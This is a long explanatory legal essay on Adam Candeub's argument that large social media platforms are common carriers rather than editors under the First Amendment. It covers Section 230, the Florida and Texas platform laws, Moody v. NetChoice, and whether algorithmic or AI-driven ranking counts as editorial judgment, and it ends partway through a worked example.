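# Adam Candeub on editorial judgment, the First Amendment and algorithmic or AI speech

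## Candeub and the First Amendment protection of editors

Adam Candeub, an American law professor turned federal official, argues that large social media platforms carry other people's messages, and that removing or ranking those messages does not give platforms the constitutional protection of a newspaper editor. On this view, a state may forbid a platform to discriminate among its users' opinions, much as it may forbid a telephone company to do so. If he is wrong, such a law resembles an order dictating what a newspaper must print, which American courts strike down.

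Editorial judgment, which courts also call editorial discretion or editorial control, means choosing, ordering and presenting material for a publication. Nobody disputes that newspapers exercise it, but Candeub denies that content moderation, meaning a platform's removal, labelling or demotion of what its users post, is editorial judgment.

### Career and writings

Candeub has spent most of his career on communications law. According to his *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*, filed with the Senate in 2026, he was a staff attorney at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2000 to 2004 and then joined Michigan State University's law college, where he became a full professor in 2012. In April 2020 he moved to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. In July the agency petitioned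 the FCC to narrow Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for what others post and for removing it. Candeub was the agency's acting head from August to December. After a few weeks at the Justice Department, he returned to Michigan State, where he stayed until January 2025.

He has also litigated the question. Twitter permanently banned the journalist Meghan Murphy, who sued in 2019 for breach of contract, promissory estoppel and unfair competition, alleging that the company had applied a changed policy to her retroactively. Candeub was one of her lawyers on appeal, but in January 2021 a California appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims. He had earlier been co-counsel for Jared Taylor, a white nationalist writer, in another failed suit over a Twitter ban. His scholarship on platforms is therefore partly an advocate's, though that is no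 reason to discount his arguments.

Candeub became the FCC's general counsel in early 2025. He has either left that post or is about to: on 1 December 2026 Langan (2026), in *Jeremy Broggi Becomes FCC General Counsel*, reported that Broggi, a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, would succeed him. President Trump had nominated Candeub that summer to run the Justice Department's antitrust division. His writings are not FCC policy, and the biography that accompanies his journalism, The Daily Signal's *Adam Candeub* (2026), describes the views in it as his own. The main ones on this subject are:

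- 2020: "Bargaining for Free Speech", in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, on common carriage, network neutrality and Section 230.
- 2021: "Reading Section 230 as Written", and "Interpreting 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(2)" with the law professor Eugene Volokh, both in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*.
- 2022: "Editorial Decision-Making and the First Amendment", in the same journal, his most direct treatment of the editor comparison.
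- June 2022: "The Common Carrier Cure for First Amendment Uncertainty", a blog post with the law professor Philip Hamburger.
- 2023: "Common Carrier Law in the 21st Century", in the *Tennessee Law Review*.
- January 2024: a Supreme Court brief with the legal scholar Adam MacLeod, supporting Florida and Texas in the cases that became *Moody v. NetChoice*.

These titles come from the questionnaire, which may be incomplete. In *DOJ nominee failed to disclose 100+ items*, a critic's account of the nomination, McNeil (2026) reported that Candeub had left more than a hundred items out of his Senate disclosures.

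### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech, or of the press". Its text mentions only Congress, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states. It does not bind private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court refused to treat a private nonprofit running New York's public-access cable channels as part of the government, even though the city had chosen it and state law required it to serve everyone. A platform that deletes a post therefore does not violate anyone's First Amendment rights, which is why Murphy had to sue under contract and consumer law.

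When a legislature passes a law to help such users, the constitutional positions reverse, and the company can object that the law interferes with *its* speech. It may call this compelled speech, which occurs when a law forces someone to express or host speech they do not want to express.

Whether that objection gets anywhere depends first on whether the company's activity counts as speech at all. An ordinary business regulation, say a rule on warehouse safety, has only to be rationally related to some legitimate purpose. Courts call this rational-basis review, and laws seldom fail it. A law that restricts protected speech faces heightened scrutiny, which comes in two strengths:

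- Intermediate scrutiny usually applies where the law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must show an important interest, unconnected with suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than the interest requires.
- Strict scrutiny usually applies where the law singles out speech for its subject or, worse, its opinion. Treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses is viewpoint discrimination. The government needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive.

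The test a court applies often decides the case. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The federal appeals court had upheld the law on rational-basis review, and the websites wanted strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three, a result Candeub had argued for in a brief on behalf of a group of scholars.

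The First Amendment protects some actions, such as burning a flag, as "expressive conduct" because they convey a message. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), where a student had taped a peace symbol to a flag, the Court looked at whether he meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. A platform has to pass something like this test if moderation is conduct, but probably not if it is editing, because the Court has never made an editor prove that the paper as a whole has a message.

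### The cases that protect compilers

Platforms rely most on the decision in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* printed editorials attacking him. A 1913 Florida statute gave any candidate whose character or record a newspaper had attacked the right to a free reply, in as conspicuous a place and in the same kind of type. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's reply. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute.

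The Court gave two reasons. First, printing a reply takes space, type and time, and an editor who foresees that cost may avoid controversy. Second, the statute intruded on the function of editors even if compliance cost nothing, because deciding what goes into a paper is itself "the exercise of editorial control and judgment". The first reason applies poorly to a website with no fixed number of pages, but the second applies well if the website is engaged in editing. Tornillo's lawyers had also argued at length that a few owners had come to dominate the news. The Court took this complaint seriously but held that it could not justify forcing editors to publish.

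*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* concerned a 1992 federal law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, on up to a third of their channels for larger systems. In 1994 the Court accepted that a cable operator speaks when it selects channels, even though other people make nearly all the programmes. But it applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the duty to carry did not depend on what any station said, and in 1997 it upheld the law by five votes to four. The Court distinguished *Tornillo* partly because a dominant newspaper cannot stop a reader from buying another paper, whereas a cable operator owns the wire into the house and can block rival programming altogether. Both sides in the platform debate cite *Turner* with good reason, since it protects a company that compiles other people's speech but also allows the state to make that company carry speech it would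 rather drop.

In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a veterans' council that ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade turned away a group that wanted to march behind its own banner. The Massachusetts courts ordered the council to admit the group under a state anti-discrimination law, but a unanimous Supreme Court reversed. Although the council had been lenient about whom it admitted and had no single theme, the Court held that a speaker who combines many voices keeps First Amendment protection and need not edit them down to an exact message. This is the hardest of the three cases for Candeub's position, because the council's light and inconsistent selection looks much like a platform's. However, the Court contrasted the parade with cable television, because spectators see each marching unit as part of a whole that the organisers have approved, while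 viewers understand a cable system to be largely a conduit.

### The cases that allow compelled hosting

In two other decisions, the owner of a space lost. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), high-school students had set up a table in a Californian shopping centre to collect signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism, and a guard told them to leave. California's highest court held that the state constitution gave them a right to stay. The US Supreme Court held that this did not violate the owner's First Amendment rights. It reasoned that visitors would not take the students' opinions for the owner's because the centre was open to the public, that the state had not prescribed any particular message, and that the owner could put up a sign disowning whatever was said.

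All of that seems to fit a social network with billions of posts, but the owner in *PruneYard* had not claimed that keeping the students out expressed anything. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), a California regulator had ordered a utility to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. The utility won, and four justices distinguished *PruneYard* on roughly this ground.

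*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) arose from a federal law that withheld funds from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. Several schools had restricted the recruiters to protest the military's exclusion of openly gay people, and FAIR, an association of law schools, argued that the law forced them to host a message they rejected. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law regulated conduct by requiring equal access and left schools free to say what they liked about the military. Arranging job interviews is not expressive in the way that a parade or an editorial page is. The schools could not make it expressive by announcing that they meant something by it, because then anyone could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it.

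*FAIR* supports Candeub's position if moderation is like scheduling interviews, a service whose purpose is not expression, but undercuts it if a feed of posts is itself the expressive product, as the parade was. The five cases contain no rule for deciding which comparison fits. They do contain four considerations, on which large platforms fare differently: whether the host's own product is expressive, whether the public will attribute the guest's words to the host, whether the duty depends on content, and whether the host controls a bottleneck.

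### The Florida and Texas laws

Two states forced the issue in 2021. Candeub supported both of their laws, in opinion pieces as well as in his Supreme Court brief.

Florida's SB 7072 applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. These platforms could not ban a candidate for office, and faced fines of $250,000 a day for banning a statewide candidate and $25,000 a day for banning any other. They also could not use algorithms to promote or suppress posts by or about candidates, or remove or restrict a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. Their main duty to other users was to be consistent. They had to publish their standards, apply them evenly, change them no more than once every thirty days and give a user a detailed reason for each removal. Users could also opt out of algorithmic ranking and sue for up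 to $100,000 over some violations.

Texas's HB 20 was simpler and in one way broader. It forbade platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to "censor" any user or post on the basis of viewpoint. Censoring included deleting a post, demoting it, cutting off its advertising income or otherwise denying it "equal access or visibility". A platform could still exclude a whole subject, but if it allowed posts on a subject, it could not favour one side. The law made exceptions for unlawful expression, incitement to crime and certain threats of violence. It also required platforms to explain how they moderate, publish reports twice a year and run an appeals process. Users and the state's attorney general could sue for an order to comply, but not for damages.

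This difference matters for the constitutional argument because Florida's law gave special privileges to particular speakers, which makes it hard to describe as a neutral duty to serve the public. The Texas ban on viewpoint discrimination is much closer to the duty of a common carrier, a business such as a telephone company that must by law serve everyone without unjust discrimination.

### What Section 230 protects

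Platforms also had a defence under Section 230, a federal statute. In 1991 a federal court rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because it had not reviewed what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court held that CompuServe's rival Prodigy, which screened its message boards, could be liable as a publisher for a defamatory post. The rulings had the perverse result that a service was safer if it moderated nothing. Congress responded in 1996 by enacting Section 230, which contains two separate protections.

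Subsection (c)(1) concerns material that a service leaves online. It provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. If a diner posts a libellous review, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the website. The protection does not cover content that the service helps to create.

Subsection (c)(2) bars liability for restricting, in good faith, material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A companion clause extends this protection to those who supply filtering tools to others.

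The two provisions overlap in practice because many courts have also applied (c)(1) to removals, reasoning that withdrawing a post is a publisher's decision. Murphy lost on this reading, which makes the good-faith condition in (c)(2) nearly irrelevant. Candeub rejects it in "Reading Section 230 as Written," where he confines (c)(1) to liability for other people's words and leaves removals to (c)(2). He and Volokh also argue that "otherwise objectionable" covers only material similar to the categories listed before it, which would exclude most political opinion. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, so under the courts' broad reading a platform could try to defeat a statute like HB 20 without a ruling on the First Amendment.

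## How Candeub separates editing from carrying other people's speech

If a newspaper prints a libellous letter from a reader, the victim can sue the newspaper. If the reader posts the same words on the newspaper's online forum, Section 230 shields the newspaper and only the reader is liable. Candeub (2020) drew this comparison in *Bargaining for Free Speech* and pointed out that telephone and telegraph companies have long had much the same immunity for what their customers say. Those companies, however, usually had to serve everyone without discrimination. Platforms received the immunity without that duty, which Candeub thinks the law should now impose.

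The 2020 article is mainly a case for a policy. Candeub defended the policy as constitutional in a 2024 guest post on a law blog, *From Prof. Adam Candeub on the Texas Social Media Law*, after the Supreme Court had heard the Florida and Texas cases but before it ruled. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. An editor answers for a publication of its own, whereas a carrier delivers messages that belong to its customers (2020 article).
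2. When a carrier turns a customer away, the question is whether it has discriminated, as in the employment and civil rights cases that courts decide every day (2020 article).
3. The largest platforms are carriers by the tests that courts have used (2024 post).
4. A legislature may decide that businesses carrying their customers' messages should "stay in their lane", and courts have respected that judgment for centuries (2024 post).
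5. A ban on viewpoint discrimination is a limited duty, because a platform can still remove whole kinds of content (2024 post).

It follows that Texas may bar a platform from discriminating among its users' opinions. The first premise is inferred from the libel comparison, since the post does not define editing. The other premises closely follow Candeub's wording.

### One opinion in four places

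Suppose a man wants towns to allow nude bathing on public beaches, and four businesses refuse to pass on his opinion.

If a newspaper declines to print someone's letter, the writer has no legal complaint, and after *Tornillo* a legislature could not give him one. Candeub's argument does not change this result, because the newspaper chose everything else on the page and would have to answer in court for any libellous letter it printed.

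He then telephones a friend to make the same case, and the phone company cuts him off. The company has broken the law, and replying that it disagrees with naturism would sound absurd, because its service has nothing to do with what callers think. Candeub writes that nobody could believe a phone company should be free to interrupt calls with "fact checks".

Probably his most useful example is email providers, which he puts in the same position. An email provider has rivals, often charges nothing and already runs software that sorts messages, yet most people would be appalled if it bounced the man's message because of his opinion. But that reaction is about what providers ought to do, and federal law does not now class email as common carriage. The example therefore shows that a non-discrimination law would be popular and perhaps sensible, but not that precedent already supports one.

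Finally, a social network removes the man's post, which Candeub thinks is the same as the telephone case. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University whose criticism had prompted the guest post, disagreed in Reason's *Social Media, Freedom of Speech, and Common Carriers*. He argued that a phone call or a letter reaches a few intended people, whereas most political discussion on social media is meant to reach a large audience at once. In his view, that kind of product usually works better if someone keeps out harassment and time-wasting.

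Candeub had already answered that carriers also delivered newspapers and magazines, which brought political discourse to a large audience. One of the first things Congress did was set special postal rates for newspapers, which under the 1792 law were between a sixth and a fiftieth of the letter rate. Somin replied that each mailed bundle still went to a particular person or small group, and that nobody displayed it to millions at once.

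Both of them have a point, because a social network both delivers posts to followers and recommends them to other users. A platform that withholds the naturist's posts from his followers is acting like a post office that withholds a magazine from its subscribers. But the comparison fails if the platform only declines to recommend him to strangers, because post offices do not suggest magazines to people who have not ordered them. Candeub does not make this distinction, but his analogy is much stronger for delivery than for recommendation.

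### Whether refusing a user is speech

Candeub's comparison with employment law fits cases where a platform simply bans a user. A court can ask whether the platform banned the user for breaking a rule or for holding an opinion, just as it asks why an employer dismissed someone. Candeub also relies on public accommodation law, which requires businesses open to the public, such as inns, to accept customers generally. Adam MacLeod, who co-wrote the 2024 Supreme Court brief with him, says the common law let such a business refuse a customer for a legally valid reason.

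These bodies of law regulate conduct and usually raise no First Amendment problem. However, *Hurley* also involved a public accommodation law. The Supreme Court did not doubt that Massachusetts could apply it to hotels and shops, but the Boston parade organisers won because a parade is itself expression. Classifying moderation as discrimination therefore does not settle whether it is also speech.

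In 2020 Candeub conceded that social media "is all about, at some level, discrimination", and he expected platforms to reply that they sell an experience favouring some posts, authors and views over others. That reply is close to the platforms' constitutional argument. He answered that courts could still ask whether a platform had a reasonable justification for its choices. This answer is workable for a regulator, but it assumes that the First Amendment does not apply, since an editor needs no reasonable justification for leaving something out.

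Candeub's reading of Section 230 is harder to reconcile with his distinction between editing and carrying other people's speech. In *Levitt v. Yelp*, businesses alleged that the review site had removed some reviews and reordered others. A federal court held that the publisher provision, subsection (c)(1), protected Yelp. Candeub objected that the businesses were not suing over what reviewers had written. Yelp, he wrote, "was making its own editorial decisions", and courts were using the provision to excuse platforms' "own speech and behavior". That makes it awkward for him to deny that such decisions are editorial when a state regulates them.

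Candeub could reply that he borrowed the word "editorial" from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which an appeals court first interpreted Section 230 broadly. He could also say that a firm can be responsible for an act without expressing anything by it, as when a shopkeeper bars a customer. This argument works well enough for account bans but is less convincing for the order of reviews on a page, which is part of what readers come to see.

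The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Editorial Discretion* reports that every federal appeals court has treated editorial discretion as protected in its own right. They include the Fifth Circuit, which held that an editorial decision to cancel a programme is not "censorship" before it later upheld HB 20. These rulings make it hard for Candeub to argue that leaving material out is mere conduct when an editor does it. He therefore has to show that platforms are not editors, which is why common carriage matters so much to him.

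### The regulatory bargain

Candeub describes common carriage as a deal in which the government gives a network firm legal privileges ("carrots") and imposes duties ("sticks"), and the public gets something that only a dominant network can supply. The privileges have included limits on liability, immunity from antitrust suits, protected monopolies and the power to take land for wires or rails. The duties have included serving all comers, connecting with rival networks and charging regulated rates. Lawyers have often explained common carriage instead as a way to control monopolies.

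Candeub's best example is the Kingsbury agreement of 1913. AT&T, which owned the only long-distance telephone network, had refused to connect with hundreds of smaller companies, so many businesses needed two telephones, one for each network. To settle a government antitrust suit, AT&T agreed to carry the smaller companies' calls, which joined more than a thousand networks into one. Candeub also quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1921 upheld a limit on a telegraph company's liability because it "was an inherent part of the rate".

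On this account, the public gets a universal communications platform. Candeub calls it a public good in the economist's sense, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone. The second condition fits badly, because a telephone company can disconnect a customer and Twitter can ban a user. If they couldn't easily do so, there would be no dispute. But the wider benefits of a network that anyone can use, such as an informed electorate, reach even people who never use it.

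Section 230 gave platforms a large privilege and, as Candeub notes, "asked very little in return". He wants Congress or regulators to renegotiate. Platforms that do not discriminate would keep the immunity of a telephone company, and courts would read the separate protection for removals narrowly. He modeled this mild duty on the FCC's 2015 network neutrality rule for broadband companies, proposing to forbid discrimination "absent any valid business or technical reason", so that only the most egregious cases would count. HB 20, the Texas law he later defended, contains no such exception for business reasons. A platform that removed an opinion because advertisers were leaving might therefore comply with Candeub's 2020 standard and still violate HB 20.

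The idea soon reached the Supreme Court in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021), which arose because Donald Trump had blocked critics from his Twitter account while president. The Court dismissed the case as moot, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to suggest that legislatures might treat platforms as common carriers. Thomas cited Candeub's article for the history of the carrier's duty to serve, and for the point that governments had sometimes given carriers special favours in exchange. No other justice joined his opinion, which has no force as precedent.

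The idea of a bargain is persuasive as history but incomplete as a constitutional argument. Congress granted the immunity in 1996 without requiring neutrality, and it expressly protected good-faith removals, so Texas was not enforcing a deal the platforms had made when it added a duty 25 years later. Even when a government bargains openly, it cannot always attach such a condition. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred publicly funded broadcasters from airing editorials.

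### The tests for a common carrier

The 2024 post lists five tests that courts have used: whether a firm is affected with a public interest, has monopoly power, works in transport or communications, receives compensating benefits such as protection from liability, and offers everyone a uniform contract. Candeub says the platforms meet all five, while Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says they meet none.

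The public interest test comes from *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), which allowed a state to regulate what grain warehouses charged. Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, asked why the same reasoning would not cover anyone who sold a calico gown or a city mansion. *What's in a Name?* (Yoo, 2024) recounts that the Court eventually agreed that the phrase had no clear limits and abandoned it in 1934. Even Thomas has called it "hardly helpful". Yoo is just as doubtful about the transport and communications test, because an industry's name does not explain why the law regulates it.

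Candeub and Yoo agree that inns and ferries had duties to serve whether or not they had rivals, and that the legal scholar Bruce Wyman made monopoly the central justification for such duties in 1904. Candeub uses this history to rebut Somin, who thinks the carrier argument fails because platforms cannot stop an idea from spreading. Somin points out that the claims platforms suppressed about Covid and Hunter Biden's laptop circulated widely on Fox News and elsewhere. If reaching a distinctive audience were enough to make a firm a carrier, a state could force Fox News to broadcast left-wing opinions.

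Candeub's fallback argument is that platforms do have market power. A social network is more valuable the more people use it, so users find it hard to leave, and he cites the left-wingers who stayed on X under Elon Musk. Somin answers that X's use in the United States fell by 23 per cent after Musk bought it in late 2022. The figure supports both sides, since it shows that many people could leave but most stayed, even though many of them disliked the owner. Courts have also differed on whether platforms have such power. In November 2025 a federal judge found that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a monopoly.

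Even a proven monopoly might not be enough. Yoo reads *Tornillo* and *Turner* together to mean that economic dominance does not reduce a speaker's rights, and that the cable companies lost because of their physical wire into each home. No platform has such a wire, and someone banned from Facebook can reach the same readers through another site on the same phone, if those readers look there. Yoo's reading of the two cases seems better, and Candeub's point about network effects does not address it.

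Yoo accepts only one of the traditional tests for common carriers, which asks whether a business holds itself out as serving everyone without individual bargaining. Platforms appear to pass because billions of users accept the same terms, though those terms reserve a right to remove posts. Two federal appeals judges wrote in 2017 that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube are not considered common carriers because they do not offer neutral access. Somin adds that platforms have always exercised editorial judgment and that most consumers want them to. Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, concluded in 2022 that imposing common carrier status on platforms would be unconstitutional.

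The platforms' long record of moderating counts against Candeub's case that they took on a carrier's duties. A defender could reply that no carrier should escape its duties by reserving a right to break them, since a railway could then do so by printing such a right on its tickets. That is a good reply once a duty exists, but it does not help show that a business took on the duty.

The tests may be too loose to separate editing from carrying other people's speech. Candeub himself called common carriage "a sprawling collection of principles with inconsistent application" and doubted that anyone would find its defining criteria. Reid (2024) goes further in *Uncommon Carriage*, questioning whether common carriage is a coherent field and whether it helps in judging if internet regulation is constitutional.

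### Whether the label matters

Yoo argues that even if platforms met the tests, nothing would change, because a court would still have to decide whether the law restricts speech. The appeals court that reviewed Florida's law agreed that a state cannot "strip an entity of its First Amendment rights merely by labeling it". In the appeals court that upheld HB 20, Judge Andrew Oldham relied on common carriage, but one colleague disagreed and the third declined to join that part of the opinion. Thomas is an awkward ally for the common carriage argument, because he wrote in 1996 that calling a cable television rule a common carrier scheme "has no real First Amendment consequences".

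Candeub replies that the carrier label reflects a legislature's judgment that a business should not interfere with its customers' expression, and that courts have long accepted this judgment for telegraphs and telephones. He is right about the courts, but a telephone company does not claim to say anything by connecting calls, so its carrier duties never took editorial choices away from it. If moderation is not editing, a state needs only a rational basis to regulate it, and the label adds little. If it is editing, *Tornillo* is an obstacle to regulation, and no court has held that a legislature can remove that obstacle by calling the editor a carrier. The argument therefore depends on Candeub's first two premises, which the history of common carriage supports only by analogy.

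The FCC's dispute with ABC shows what can happen when the law treats broadcasters differently from other editors. Candeub was the FCC's general counsel in April 2026 when the commission began an early review of eight ABC station licences, one day after President Trump had called for the network to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Fortune (2026) reported that the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, was also trying to apply equal-time rules, which require equal airtime for competing candidates, to ABC's talk show "The View". ABC sued in August. The FCC replied that it was investigating serious allegations of unlawful discrimination by Disney, ABC's owner, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. A federal court halted the review in late November, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Court Ruling Halts FCC Early License Review of ABC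 Stations* (2026). The commission's positions are not necessarily Candeub's. They also rest on separate constitutional rules, because the Supreme Court lets the government regulate broadcasters more closely on the ground that frequencies are scarce and signals interfere with one another. Congress has expressly excluded broadcasters from the definition of a common carrier. Candeub's distinction would put ABC in the same category as newspapers, so it does not support the FCC's positions.

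### Banning nudity and banning naturists

Candeub's fifth premise is meant to reassure people who fear that a carrier law would fill their feeds with abuse. He points out that HB 20 prohibits only viewpoint discrimination. Facebook could forbid nude pictures, he writes, but it could not exclude people who argue for naturism. On this view, it could also remove harassment, as a phone company can cut off a crank caller.

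The example is clear because a photograph and an argument are easy to tell apart. Somin objects that content and viewpoint are often closely linked, since people use obscene or nasty language to emphasize a point. He also objects that many users would rather not see Holocaust denial at all. Under HB 20, a platform that allowed discussion of the Holocaust would have to carry Holocaust denial too.

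Supreme Court precedent strengthens Somin's objection. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court held that a federal ban on trademarks that disparage people was viewpoint discrimination because it penalised giving offence. If Texas courts defined viewpoint discrimination the same way, a platform's rule against racial insults could violate HB 20 even if moderators applied it to every race and party. Candeub's assurance that platforms could remove "unpleasant" material would then be wrong for much of what users find most unpleasant. A narrower definition would avoid this result, but platforms would not know which definition applied until someone sued them.

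Candeub also thinks that users can do much of this work themselves by following and blocking accounts. Somin calls such tools imperfect and says many people would find constant blocking a nuisance. In 2020 Candeub had proposed a more ambitious legal requirement that platforms let each user make certain sensitive choices, for example about political views and sexual content. This would answer part of Somin's complaint, since a user who wanted no Holocaust denial could set a filter once, and the platform would carry out the user's choice rather than its own.

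Candeub's underlying worry is government pressure. A platform that may remove whatever it likes can quietly agree when officials ask it to remove something, but if the law forbids it to discriminate, he argues, "the government cannot even ask". In 2024 he cited Brazil's demands on X and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which he feared would lead platforms to apply European rules everywhere because running two versions would cost more. Somin also opposes such pressure, but would forbid governments to force platforms either to remove posts or to carry them. That remedy is simpler when the request comes from an American official, but it cannot bind foreign governments. Candeub's argument is stronger against foreign demands, because a platform with a legal duty to its American users could not simply apply foreign removals to them.

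Candeub finds ranking a harder problem than removal. In 2020 he admitted that it is "never clear" how particular posts get to the top of a feed, and he found search results even more complex. He thought checking search results for fairness would probably require the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission to examine companies' algorithms under some kind of secrecy order.

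## Whether ranking by algorithm counts as editing

A recommender algorithm is software that selects and ranks the posts each user sees, often by predicting what the user will engage with. Usually nobody at the platform has read a post before the software ranks it, whereas an editor at the *Miami Herald* could read every letter before printing it. If editing requires a person to judge the material, much of what platforms do may not be editing. Candeub could argue this without calling platforms common carriers, but he has barely done so.

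### What Candeub says about algorithms

Candeub's fullest statement on automation is a few pages of a Supreme Court brief. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. Kolde, Gura and Candeub (2022) supported neither side in *Brief of Amici Curiae Institute for Free Speech and Professor Adam Candeub*. They wrote that some algorithms "may involve platforms' expressive judgments", while others only respond to what users do, such as by promoting whatever gets the most clicks. They argued that a court would have to find out how the algorithm works and "who is asking it to do the work".

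They said that Twitter's first feed listed tweets in chronological order, so readers learned almost nothing from the order except who had posted before whom. But they said an algorithm that deletes whatever the platform considers "misinformation" might count as developing new information. The platform would then have no Section 230 protection for its decision, though it would keep whatever First Amendment protection its own speech has.

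Like his remarks on Yelp, this complicates his defence of HB 20. Deleting "misinformation" often means deleting an opinion, and if that is an expressive judgment, Texas has to explain why it may override that judgment. Candeub could reply that "development" is only a term in a statute, but he would find it harder to dismiss the phrase "expressive judgments".

Ten months earlier, Candeub (2022) had taken a harder line in *Returning the Communications Decency Act to Its Text and Purpose*, writing that Section 230 does not protect the "traffic prioritizations" by which platforms give people what they want. That seems to cover the click-driven ranking that the later brief treated as possibly mere transmission. He also argued that artificial intelligence makes platforms *more* responsible. A court had thought in 1997 that no online service could examine every post, but Candeub argued that software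 can now do so at reasonable cost, and that "given the control that AI allows the platforms" they should answer for what they carry. Neither text addresses whether a machine's decision can be anyone's editorial judgment.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Moody

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Florida and Texas laws are constitutional. NetChoice and another trade association, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law as a whole. In the federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit had blocked most of Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit had upheld the Texas law on the ground that moderation is "not speech" at all.

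All nine justices agreed to vacate both judgments, which cancels them without deciding who should win. A facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and neither appeals court had made that comparison. Both had focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, although the laws might also cover direct messages and other services. The Court sent the cases back for the lower courts to work out what each law covers and then make that comparison.

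Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless discussed the main feeds, because she thought the Fifth Circuit had seriously misunderstood the law. She concluded from *Tornillo*, *Turner*, *Hurley* and the utility newsletter case that the First Amendment protects a company when it compiles other people's speech into an expressive product and the state makes it include something it would rather leave out. The company keeps that protection even if it leaves out very little. Facebook and YouTube publish standards on what they disfavour and write algorithms to apply them. HB 20 would make them present posts they object to.

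Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. Kagan answered that a state may not restrict private speech to improve the balance of debate, and that HB 20 would therefore probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

Only five justices joined this analysis of the main feeds: Kagan, Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted the general principles but did not join the part applying them to Texas. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself, Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called the bulk of the opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks the Court did not need to make to decide the case (Hudson, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, 2024). Alito has a technical point, since the Court vacated the judgments for a different reason. But Kagan wrote this part to guide the lower courts, and within two months one federal appeals court had cited it as a holding.

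Kagan, writing for the majority, also left open in a footnote how to treat feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standards about content.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in full but wrote separately about algorithms and AI. If people decide to remove posts backing a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects the removals even when no person checks each one. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would have made the choice if a platform's owners handed the job to an AI tool and told it to remove "hateful" content. She did not answer, but her doubts matter because the discussion of the main feeds had no majority without her vote.

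Alito would have demanded more from the platforms in every case. He read the precedents to require a compiler to show that it selects and arranges the material, that it uses the compilation to make some collective point, and that the unwanted speech would affect that message. He considered some hosts "passive receptacles" that put out whatever goes in. He complained that the platforms had not revealed how their algorithms work, and he doubted that decisions even the programmers cannot explain are as expressive as an editor's.

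### What remains of Candeub's premises

Kagan's majority opinion rejected Candeub's distinction between editors and carriers as he applies it to the main feeds. She held that a feed made entirely of customers' messages can be the platform's own expressive product. Removing a post from the feed is therefore not simply a refusal of service that a court can judge as it would judge discrimination by an employer. She also did not accept that a ban on viewpoint discrimination is a modest duty. Candeub had stressed how much a platform could still remove under HB 20, but Kagan emphasized that the law barred it from acting against a post because of the opinion expressed.

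The majority did not decide whether platforms meet the tests for a common carrier, although Alito and Thomas both wanted courts to consider it. It also left open how the laws apply to services other than the main feeds, and Kagan gave Gmail's filtering of incoming messages as an example. Email is Candeub's best analogy, so his argument may still work there. Nothing in *Moody* would clearly prevent Texas from forbidding email providers to block messages because of the opinions expressed in them.

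Candeub published his main writings on platforms before the ruling, so they do not address it. His most natural reply would be Alito's argument that a feed of billions of unrelated posts expresses no collective point. But in *Hurley* the Court had already protected a parade with no single theme.

### One post and three kinds of software

If a user posts that the followers of some religion are cruel to women and almost nobody sees the post, whether that counts as editing by the platform depends on how its software ranks posts.

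The platform may have a written rule against calling the followers of any religion cruel, and a filter that deletes posts that break it. The judgment comes from the people who wrote the rule. Under Kagan's reasoning, the First Amendment protects the deletion. Barrett agrees in her concurrence, while Alito would also ask whether the feed has a message that the post would affect. Automating the deletion doesn't help Candeub's argument here, and his own 2022 example about "misinformation" also suggests that the deletion is protected.

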